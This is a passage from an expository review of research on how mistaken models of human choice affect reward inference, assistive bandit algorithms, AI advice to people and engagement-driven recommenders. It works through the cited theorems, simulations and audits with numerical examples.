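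### How much damage a small error can do

Designers improve their models gradually, so they need to know whether a slightly better choice model gives slightly better inferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging theorem about this and one encouraging one. Both measure the choice model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to the probability the model gives it, with each action weighted by its true probability. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

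A discouraging theorem applies to choices on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the model but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

The proof constructs this person by giving them an irrational attraction to the exact actions in the data. Suppose the options run from 0 to 1. The system sees someone choose 1 and infers that they like high numbers. They actually like low numbers, but are irrationally drawn to a range right next to 1. The range is so narrow that they would hardly ever choose from it, so their overall behaviour almost matches the model's predictions. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the quirk has to coincide with whatever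 the system observes.

The encouraging theorem excludes people like this by assuming strong log-concavity. It then gives a limit on the average error:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the unknown reward, bends downwards everywhere, and c is the minimum amount of bend. Such a curve has at most one peak, so once an action becomes less likely as the reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. In an example from Hong and colleagues, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if the chocolate improves.

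The condition can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, where θ is the unknown reward. As θ increases, moving up is the best choice below 4, stops being the best choice between 4 and 6, and becomes the best choice again above 6.

#### Putting numbers into the bounds

In the canteen example, suppose the unknown reward is the salad's utility minus the burger's, and the designer knows that it lies between −3 and 3. For the noisily rational model with β = 1, c is then 0.045, so 2/c is about 44. The customer orders salad on 30% of days, but the model would predict 75% for someone with their preferences. The divergence between the two is 0.446, so the limit on the squared error is 44 × 0.446, or about 20. The app's actual squared error is (1.10 + 0.85)² = 3.8, which is well within the limit but large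 enough to make the app rank the wrong dish first.

To guarantee the right order, the limit would have to be below 1.10² = 1.21. This requires a divergence below 0.027, which means that the customer notices the salad on at least 86% of days. The app actually gets the order right whenever they notice it on more than two-thirds of days, so the guarantee is cautious but not useless here. (Hong and colleagues require log-concavity of the person's true behaviour as well, and this customer doesn't satisfy it, because their chance of ordering a burger levels off at 60% however good the salad gets. With unlimited data, the limit holds as long as the assumed model satisfies the condition.)

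The guarantees are much weaker for planning over many steps. Hong and colleagues derive limits on the divergence for two biases. If the person is wrong about how the world works, the limit is

2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) / (1 − γ)² × Δ

Here Δ is the sum of the differences between the probabilities the person believes and those the system assumes, taken for the action where they differ most. With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier on Δ is 800. If the person discounts the future by a different factor from the one assumed, the limit is

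2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × (difference between the factors) / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

If a person discounts at 0.8 and the system assumes 0.9, this gives 8 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 40. Multiplying either figure by 2/c gives a limit on the reward error.

With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the assumed planner's values for two actions can differ by at most 20, so no behaviour can diverge from the model by more than about 21. The limit of 40 for the discounting error therefore excludes nothing. The limit for false beliefs also excludes nothing once the person misjudges the chance of some outcome by about 1.3 percentage points.

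#### What the tests found

Actual errors may be much smaller than these limits, so Hong and colleagues measured them in simulations. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, and the system had to infer the value of the goal. The person had a 30% chance of slipping on each move. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, while others were too short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew gradually as the person's behaviour moved further from the system's model. The same was true in a version of Lunar Lander where the system had to infer the position of the landing pad, for simulated players with false beliefs about the thrusters and for players who were still learning.

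The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as a stand-in for a real human. They then tested choice models ranging from a near-perfect player to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the system inferred the position of the landing pad.

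This is encouraging, but the test was quite easy. Every intermediate model blended the near-perfect player with the correct model, so it improved everywhere at once, whereas a real improvement may correct one bias and leave others unchanged. Pooling the recordings also removed the differences between the 10 players, and the system had only one unknown number to infer in every experiment.

### Why a tiny error can still be ruinous

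Skalse and Abate studied the same problem and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In 2022, they proved that a wrong discount factor removes the guarantee of finding the right course of action, but they expected a nearly correct factor to give a nearly correct result. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is not guaranteed.

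One way to measure the distance between two reward functions is to compare how they rank courses of action. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and around 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. The same applies to any error about how the world works. The noisily rational model and the other standard models all have this weakness.

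Very different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination or stop at an inn on the way. Add 890 to the reward for reaching the inn, and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the step after it. A traveller with a discount factor of 0.89 counts the later loss as 0.89 × 1,000 = 890, so the changes cancel out and the traveller behaves as before. With a factor of 0.9, the loss counts as 900, and the inn becomes worse by 10. If the traveller's factor is 0.89 but the system uses 0.9, the system can't tell from the traveller's behaviour whether the rewards include these changes, yet they affect which route it ranks higher. Larger changes increase this difference without limit. With 8,900 and 10,000, the inn becomes worse by 100.

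Errors about how the world works can hide rewards in a similar way. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid, where someone who tries to step right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose the straight step is worth −1 and each diagonal step is worth 2. Trying to go right is then worth 1 on average, the same as if all three steps were worth 1. Without slipping, going right is worth −1 under the first set of rewards and 1 under the second. A system that is wrong about the slipping can therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants.

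Strong log-concavity excludes these cases because it prevents two different rewards from producing the same behaviour. If they did, the downward bend would make every action more likely at the point halfway between them, and the probabilities would add up to more than one. Hong and colleagues therefore assume away the hidden rewards on which Skalse and Abate's proof depends. They explicitly set aside the problem of telling such rewards apart, because they regard it as separate from the effect of a wrong choice model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that most real problems have several rewards that fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown log-concavity to be typical.

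The two teams also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the inferred and true reward numbers, so a very slight preference for salad is close to a very slight preference for burger, even though the two put different dishes first. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the strength of a preference, so it treats these two as opposites and counts some errors that would hardly bother the customer as complete failures.

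Finally, Hong and colleagues limit the average error for one true reward, whereas a single bad case breaks Skalse and Abate's guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may disappear if the designer can restrict the possible rewards. For instance, if only one step carries a reward, no other step can carry a compensating loss, so a wrong discount factor may do no harm.

More recent work still needs such restrictions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error when learning from finite data, but only for people who fit the noisily rational model. For other people, the method still produces a definite answer, which may not be the reward they are pursuing.

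How much a small error matters therefore depends largely on how many kinds of preference the system allows for. A thermostat that infers one preferred temperature resembles Hong and colleagues' experiments, and a slightly better choice model will probably give it a slightly better estimate. A general assistant that infers rewards with a large neural network can represent many more of the compensating rewards that Skalse and Abate describe. Its designers can't avoid the problem by looking up the right discount factor, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

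## When is help based on a wrong model worse than no help?

A wrong inference does no harm until a system acts on it. If the canteen app never ordered anything, misjudging its customer would not affect their lunch. To find out when help becomes harmful, we need a setting that includes the person's choices, the assistant's actions and what would have happened without the assistant. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* provides such a setting for people who are still learning what they like.

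It builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player has several options, called arms. Each pays a random reward, and the player doesn't know the averages. To earn as much as possible over many rounds, the player has to try arms to learn about them, but also has to spend enough rounds on the arm that seems best. The assistive version puts an assistant between the player and the arms, and each round has three steps:

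1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms played and the rewards received so far.
2. The assistant plays an arm, which may be a different one, based on the person's suggestions and its own earlier choices.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant played and gets the reward. The assistant never sees the reward.

The assistant's only aim is to maximise the person's total reward, so it has no goal error.

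In this setting, an assistant can always avoid net harm by doing whatever the person suggests. The person then does exactly as well as they would alone, however good or bad their choices are. So an assistant can leave the person worse off than no help only by overruling a suggestion, and its only reason to overrule one is its model of how the person chooses. This guarantee assumes that making a suggestion doesn't itself make the person worse off and that people suggest what they would have chosen alone. It doesn't cover an assistant that acts first, because that assistant has no suggestion to follow.

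### How an assistant can trap someone who is still learning

A simple way to improve on copying is to count the person's suggestions and always play the most frequent one. This works well for someone who already knows which arm is best and picks it more often than any other, with random slips. The paper proves that the assistant's total expected loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game goes on. Suppose one arm is worth 0.7 a round and the other 0.4, and the person picks the better one 75% of the time. The limit is

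(0.7 − 0.4) / (√0.75 − √0.25)² = 2.24

Without help, this person loses 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 per round, so the total loss passes 2.24 after about 30 rounds and keeps growing.

The same policy can trap someone who is still learning. Suppose a new customer at the canteen is choosing between pasta and curry. The pasta is always worth 0.4 to them. The curry is worth 1 on four days out of five and 0 on the fifth, for an average of 0.8, but they don't know this yet. They ask for whichever dish has the better average so far, except that every fifth day they try the other one. The app orders the dish they have asked for most often, and follows the latest request if there is a tie.

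| Day | Alone | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders curry, which is bad (0) | Asks for curry and gets it; it is bad (0) |
| 2–4 | Orders pasta (0.4 a day) | Asks for pasta and gets it (0.4 a day) |
| 5 | Tries curry again; it is good (1), so its average rises to 0.5 | Asks for curry but gets pasta, which leads by 3 requests to 2 |
| 6–9 | Orders curry, which is good every day (1 a day) | Asks for pasta, because curry's average is still 0 |
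| 10 | Tries pasta (0.4) and goes back to curry the next day | Asks for curry but gets pasta, which leads by 7 requests to 3 |

With the app, the person never tastes the curry again, so one bad lunch permanently fixes their opinion of it. After 100 days the app has recorded 79 requests for pasta and 21 for curry, which looks like strong evidence that they prefer pasta. Without the app, the person would average 0.72 a day in the long run, eating curry on four days out of five and pasta on the fifth. With it they average 0.4, a net harm of 0.32 a day.

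Someone who already knew that the curry was better, but ordered pasta by mistake every fifth day, would also average 0.72 alone. The app would correct their mistakes and raise the average to 0.8. The same policy harms the learner because it treats experiments as mistakes and prevents them, so whether it helps or harms depends on why the person orders the second dish.

The paper proves its lock-in result for a simpler learner, who always suggests the arm with the best average so far and never experiments. The person already knows the value of one arm, like the pasta, but not the other. Once they suggest the known arm and the assistant plays it, they learn nothing about the other arm, so they keep suggesting the known one, and every suggestion adds to its lead. This has some chance of happening when the other arm is better, so the average loss per round never shrinks to zero. But this learner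 could also get stuck alone, so the proof shows that the assistant fails to rescue them, not that it harms them. In the canteen, the app does harm because the person would not have stayed stuck without it.

A small change to the policy removes the trap. The assistant occasionally plays each arm on its own initiative, less and less often but never stopping, and otherwise plays the most frequent suggestion. The person then keeps learning about every arm. As long as they suggest the arm with the best average more often than any other, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. The person doesn't need to experiment or know at the start which arm is best. However, the guarantee covers only the long run and doesn't limit how many bad choices come first. The newest guarantees for assistance games are more precise about speed, but those in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*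 (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) require the person to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant to see the reward.

Recommenders can create a similar trap without overruling anyone. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who turns down the best item because they underestimate it. Having never tried it, they have no reason to change their mind, so they turn it down again. Yao and colleagues point out that this error depends on what the system recommended before, so random noise is a poor model of it. They designed an algorithm that copes with such users, though its losses are larger when users learn more slowly. They tested it only on synthetic data.

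A system also takes longer to infer what people prefer when they are still learning it themselves, even if the system allows for their learning. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that observes only whether users accept a recommendation, not how much they enjoy it. To identify the best option with at most a δ chance of error, the system needs a number of recommendations that grows in proportion to 1/δ. If it could observe users' enjoyment, the number would grow only with log(1/δ). Reducing the chance of error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as many recommendations, rather than a fixed number of extra ones.

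### What the simulations found

To measure how much a wrong model costs, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* reports an experiment with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm paid either 1 or 0, with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. Five simulated people were learners:

- The ε-greedy learner picks the arm with the best average 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise.
- The win-stay-lose-shift learner repeats an arm that has just paid and switches to another at random if it hasn't.
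- The Thompson-sampling learner picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.
- The upper-credible-limit learner favours arms that could still turn out to be good, with some random noise.
- The Gittins learner follows a strategy that is optimal for a player who discounts future rewards and plays forever.

A sixth simulated person already knew which arm was best and picked it except for random slips. The researchers trained a separate neural network to assist each of the six, then tested every assistant with every person. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

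| Actual person | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes they already know | Assistant assumes ε-greedy | Assistant assumes Gittins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 | −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 | −2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 | −1.53 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 | +0.74 |
| Gittins | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 | −0.71 |
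| Already knows | +1.46 | +1.46 | +0.24 | −3.09 |

The best of four such arms gives an average reward of 0.8 per round, so perfect play would yield about 40 over the 50 rounds. The ε-greedy learner's loss of 3.95 is about a tenth of that.

Four of the five learners did worse than they would have alone when the assistant assumed that they already knew what they liked. The upper-credible-limit learner gained with either model, perhaps because even a naive assistant can remove some of the random noise from the learner's choices. A wrong choice model therefore doesn't always cause net harm, and may only make the help less useful.

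Some wrong models were also much safer than others. The assistant trained for an ε-greedy learner helped all four suboptimal learners, meaning everyone in the table who was still learning except the Gittins learner. The ε-greedy learner, however, did worse than with no help when paired with any assistant except the one trained for it. Training for the Gittins learner was a poor choice. The paper says this assistant hurt performance across the board, although its table shows one gain, of 0.74 for the upper-credible-limit learner.

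The Gittins learner lost 0.71 even with the assistant trained for it. The researchers attribute this to their training method, which found only approximately optimal policies. The learner was already so good that a slightly imperfect assistant made its results worse, whereas an assistant that copied the learner's choices would have caused no loss.

The experiment used only simulated learners that follow simple rules, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know what rules people actually follow. The arms also stayed the same throughout, whereas in many real tasks one choice affects which options come next. The results show that a wrong model can make otherwise useful help harmful, but not how often this happens outside a simulation.

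The researchers also tried two other arrangements, with similar results. In one, the person and the assistant took turns. In the other, the assistant either played an arm itself or let the person play, and could learn about the person only by letting them play. In this second arrangement, an assistant trained for a learner first played the arms more or less evenly, so that the person could learn what each was worth. It then let the person play, observed which arm they chose, and finally took over and played that arm. An assistant trained for someone who already knew what each arm was worth skipped the first stage.

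### Why a better chooser can be harder to help

The win-stay-lose-shift learner gained the most from the right assistant, even though its strategy works poorly alone. It abandons a good arm after a single failure, so it spends a fixed share of its time on worse arms forever. But after the assistant plays an arm, the learner suggests the same arm again if it gave a reward and a different one if it didn't, so the assistant can infer exactly what happened.

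An assistant that knows this rule can work out every reward without seeing any. It can then treat the suggestions as reports of the rewards, not as advice, and follow the best strategy for someone who sees the rewards directly. The paper proves that this pair can match the best possible player. In the experiment, their total regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided player. An assistant that assumed the same suggestions came from someone who already knew the rewards would misread them badly, and this mistake turned a gain of 3.75 into a loss of 1.97.

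A person who chooses well alone may reveal much less to the assistant. Someone who has tried an arm 20 times will probably suggest it again whether or not it gave a reward in the last round, so the assistant can infer little about that reward from the suggestion. The assistant can't use what the person has learned if their choices don't reveal it.

The paper expresses this limit in bits of information. If an assistant is to pick the wrong arm with a probability of at most f, the person's choices have to carry at least

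(1 − f) × log₂(number of arms) − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and a 10% chance of error, this is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits. With 16 arms it is 2.6. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the assistant also has to interpret the choices correctly. In the simulations, people whose first five choices carried more information ended up with lower regret when assisted (a correlation of −0.82).

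Win-stay-lose-shift works so well only because the assistant can overrule a suggestion after learning from it. In the other two arrangements, every choice the assistant observed also took effect, and the strategy was much less appealing. So the result doesn't mean that people should choose badly to help their assistants.

### When advice costs more than it is worth

People don't reliably ignore advice when they should, so an assistant that only advises is less safe than it looks, even though it can't overrule anyone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* expresses the improvement from advice as the value of the AI's information minus a penalty for how the person uses it. The value is how much the advice would reduce the average error of an ideal reasoner with the person's own knowledge, so it is never negative. The penalty is the average distance between the ideal reasoner's answer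 and the person's. The formula is exact for squared error and a family of similar measures.

Suppose someone is estimating a quantity with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They have one reading of it, and the reading's error also has a variance of 1. The best estimate is half the reading, so a reading of 1.5 gives an estimate of 0.75. The average squared error of this method is 0.5. Now an AI looks at the same evidence and reports the same reading. The person mistakes this for an independent second reading, adds the two together and divides by three, which gives 1. The AI has added no information, and counting the same reading twice raises their average squared error from 0.5 to 0.556.

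The first row of the table below shows this case. In the other rows, the AI has different evidence, but the person still mistakenly treats it as independent of their own. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so the person's own reading has a precision of 1.

| AI's precision | Share of its evidence the person already has | Value of information | Penalty | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
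| 1 | All | 0 | 0.056 | −0.056 |
| 0.5 | Three quarters | 0.011 | 0.031 | −0.020 |
| 1 | None | 0.167 | 0 | +0.167 |

In the second row, the AI has useful information, but its advice still makes the person worse off. The paper proves that advice always helps someone who double-counts in this way if they already have less than half of the AI's evidence. If they have more than half, the AI must be precise enough to make up for the double-counting. In this example, if they share three quarters of the evidence, the AI would need a precision above 1.

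The AI's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will help. In the paper's example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If their evidence is independent, two flags raise it to 83.1%. If they read the same evidence in the same way, the second flag adds nothing, but a doctor who doesn't realise this will be far too confident.

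Yes-or-no decisions differ a little, as Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. An AI that repeats all of a person's evidence does no harm, because counting everything twice doesn't change which side the evidence favours, but repeating only part of it can do harm, because that part then outweighs the rest. In their model, someone who is right 76.0% of the time alone would be right 74.9% of the time if an AI repeated half of their evidence and they took it for new. Trusting the AI less than is warranted can protect against this.

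Professional radiologists make the same kind of mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 of them to diagnose past cases from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them didn't improve the average quality of diagnosis. It improved when the AI was confident and got worse when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and also treated them as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving advice too little weight can't make it harmful by itself, whereas treating it as independent can. (They measured quality by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.)

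Advice can still help a lot when people use it badly. Kong and colleagues also analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Those working with GPT-4o would have done even better by accepting its answers, so they missed some of the possible benefit, but the help did not leave them worse off overall.

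### How a correct model goes out of date

The size of the penalty also changes as people learn to use the help. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from up to three test results chosen by an algorithm. The true weights of the tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Each test the doctor doesn't see adds the square of its true weight to the average squared error, and each test the doctor sees adds the square of the difference between the doctor's weight and the true one.

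| Results shown | Error the first time | Error after the doctor has learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.0925 | 0.09 |

An algorithm that assumes the doctor reads the tests correctly will show all three, and the doctor will at first do worse than with no results. An algorithm with the right model of the doctor will withhold the first test, because the doctor overrates it so much that seeing it makes the doctor's decisions worse.

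But suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, they make one large error and then none. With only the second and third, they never learn to use the first, so their error stays at 0.09 for every patient. Showing all three gives the lower total error from the third patient onwards. The algorithm's model of the doctor was correct at first, but if the algorithm treats it as permanent, it will keep withholding the first test to prevent a mistake the doctor would make only once. This does not settle whether the better long-run result justifies the large error made on the first patient.

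Allowing for learning doesn't fully solve the problem, because the algorithm also has to predict correctly what the doctor will learn. Suppose it assumes that the first test's true weight is 0.2 instead of 0.3, and that each use of the test halves the doctor's error. It correctly predicts that the doctor will start with a weight of 0.8. After one use it predicts 0.5, but the doctor's actual weight is 0.55. After two uses it predicts 0.35, and the actual weight is 0.425. The gap grows towards 0.1 because the doctor learns from the patients and moves towards 0.3, while the algorithm predicts a move towards 0.2. Noti and colleagues note that a real algorithm would probably correct its own weights too, which would reduce the gap.

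## What goes wrong when recommenders treat clicks as preferences?

A large recommender has far more evidence about its users than any of these assistants has. It records billions of clicks, and its engineers can test a change to the feed on a random sample of people before adopting it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this evidence can still mislead a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have eaten them while hoping someone would take the bowl away.

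### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Their model divides each user into two selves. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one, even if the reflective self would rather stop.

Four quantities describe a session:

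- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it wants more.
- W is the value of spending the same time away from the app.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each one uses up time worth W. Therefore:

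average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both averages are zero. The table shows what happens to one user under different feeds when W = 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Slightly moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
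| Very moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish than that | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Padded out | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Switching from the first feed to the second makes sessions 20% longer and leaves the user 20% worse off. A platform that measures benefit by time spent will adopt this change and look for similar ones. Engagement keeps rising until p passes 5/6, when the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The platform can't predict this from its records.

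Three of these feeds keep the user for ten items, with net benefits of 0, 10 and 2, so the platform can't tell them apart by session length. The impulsive self plays no part in the padded feed, which resembles a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A platform that relies on engagement can therefore misjudge even users with perfect self-control.

Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake if moreish items tend to be more valuable. Suppose v = 2 + p and q is still 0.8. The user then does best at p = 0.55, viewing 6.2 items for a net benefit of 6.5. A platform that maximises time spent will raise p to 0.90, where the user views 14.5 items and has a net benefit of zero.

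With the true model of its users, the same platform would choose the feed that is best for them, so by the substitution test this is a choice-model error. Whether the error causes net harm depends on the baseline. Users can end up much worse off than with the original feed, but never worse off on average than with no app, because they foresee how long they will scroll and stay away if the visit isn't worth it. A user without that foresight can end up worse off than with no app. If they kept opening it at p = 0.9, they would view 14 items and lose 4 units of utility on an average visit.

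### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them, and the owner eats far more than they want to. The manufacturer has no reason to encourage this, since it makes money only if owners like the pantry in the long run. The pantry's predictions are correct, because the owner eats whatever it orders.

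The paper calls a task an inversion problem when its goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so the system has to work backwards from behaviour to that state. A submarine's sonar similarly converts the return times of sound waves into distances, which requires the physics of sound in water. A recommender likewise needs psychology. More data about what the owner eats will improve the pantry's forecasts of what they will eat, but won't help it infer whether they are glad they ate it. Balancing several goals doesn't help either if the data measure nothing the owner cares about.

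Self-control is only one source of the problem. People also explore too little, so their past clicks understate how much variety they would enjoy. Systems that learn from experts can have similar problems. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, and an algorithm that predicts their reports will learn those errors too.

Identifying an inversion problem is easier than solving one. Kleinberg and colleagues write that psychology mostly predicts the direction of an effect (for example, that haste makes people rely more on stereotypes), whereas an algorithm needs its size. They know of no formal technique that combines psychology and machine learning to solve the whole problem.

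### Why recommending only worthwhile things can fail

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, explain why recommenders often can't fix this problem by working out what is good for people and showing them that. One of the three joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs and first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, but returned it unwatched four months later. That author eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

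Their model gives every item an enrichment value, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The options include whatever the user could be doing off the platform. The paper's examples are a person who might otherwise gamble online and a student who should be revising for an exam. Suppose λ = 0.25 and the values are as follows.

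| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational video on language models | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat video | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Exam revision | 12 | 2 | 4.5 |

If the platform recommends the informational video to the gambler, they ignore it and gamble, which gives them 0. The popular science show is tempting enough to keep them from gambling and gives them 6. The student is better off with the informational video, because they find it dull and go back to revising, which gives them 12. The popular science show would cause the student a net harm of 6, even though it is a decent programme. An extra recommendation can also do damage. If the platform shows the gambler the cat video alongside the science show, they choose the cat video and get 1 instead of 6.

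Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user does something else. To follow this policy, a platform has to know roughly what its users would otherwise be doing and how much they would benefit from it, which it can't learn from click records alone.

In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this policy gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment when the alternatives off the platform were tempting but offered little enrichment, because it kept people on the platform. The researchers got a similar result for their policy using film ratings from the MovieLens website, although they had to simulate the clicks. Both tests generated users' behaviour from the researchers' own model,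 so the results show how much the policy gains if the model is right but don't test whether it is. The researchers think the model suits Netflix or YouTube, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds where people take in almost everything they see.

### A mistaken model or a revenue goal?

Each of these theories assumes that the platform wants to serve its users. But real platforms earn money from attention, so a harmful feed could also come from a goal error, in which the company understands its users well enough but ranks by clicks because clicks bring in revenue. Researchers outside the company see only the ranking, and they may not be able to tell which explanation is right because both predict a feed full of things that people click on.

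Removing the profit motive might not solve the problem. In the two-selves paper, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser plugin that re-ranks a feed purely for the user's benefit. If the plugin can learn only from the user's activity, it too will favour whatever the user engages with most.

Platforms may be less naive than these models assume. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe the usual ranking score on large platforms as a weighted sum of predicted engagement, quality signals from surveys and the outputs of classifiers that enforce the platform's policies. A company that surveys its users must suspect that clicks are an imperfect guide. If it still gives engagement most of the weight, a goal error becomes the more plausible explanation. Lazar and colleagues also caution that there is mixed rigorous evidence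 on whether recommenders cause the harms people blame on them.

#### Quick and slow choices on Facebook

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether a recommender infers people's preferences less accurately when it learns from hasty choices. They studied people's bias towards their own group, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions.

In the first laboratory experiment, 981 people each chose four films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that signaled race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow timer, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants with more time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if someone from their own group recommended it, compared with 3.1 points for those in a hurry. The researchers then trained one ranking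 algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the participants' choices showed no clear bias in either condition, and hurrying them didn't increase it. The algorithms still favoured the participants' own group, by 3.3 places after hurried choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. Ranking can magnify a tiny difference. If an algorithm predicts click rates of 17.1% for one film and 17.0% for another, it will put the first higher every time. The algorithms weren't designed to earn revenue, so the experiments show that treating choices as preferences is enough to produce a biased ranking.

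Agan and colleagues then audited two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, which people mostly scroll past quickly, and People You May Know ranks potential friends, whom people consider more carefully. In video interviews, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each personal post among the first 60 in their feed. Interviewers noted each poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed put those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher, with a standard error of 0.21. The users' ratings showed no preference for posts by people of their own race.

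The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know among 436 of these users, and could rule out a bias of more than 0.19 places. When they repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, News Feed favoured the user's own religion by 1.11 places. They again detected no bias in People You May Know, but with so few users they couldn't rule out a bias of up to 0.84 places.

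The bias also seems to build up. Of the ten posts American users most wanted to see, 44.7% came from their own group. The share was 50.5% for the first ten posts News Feed showed them and 59.9% for the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. If the algorithm learns from those reactions and comments, they will give it even more evidence of a preference that users don't report.

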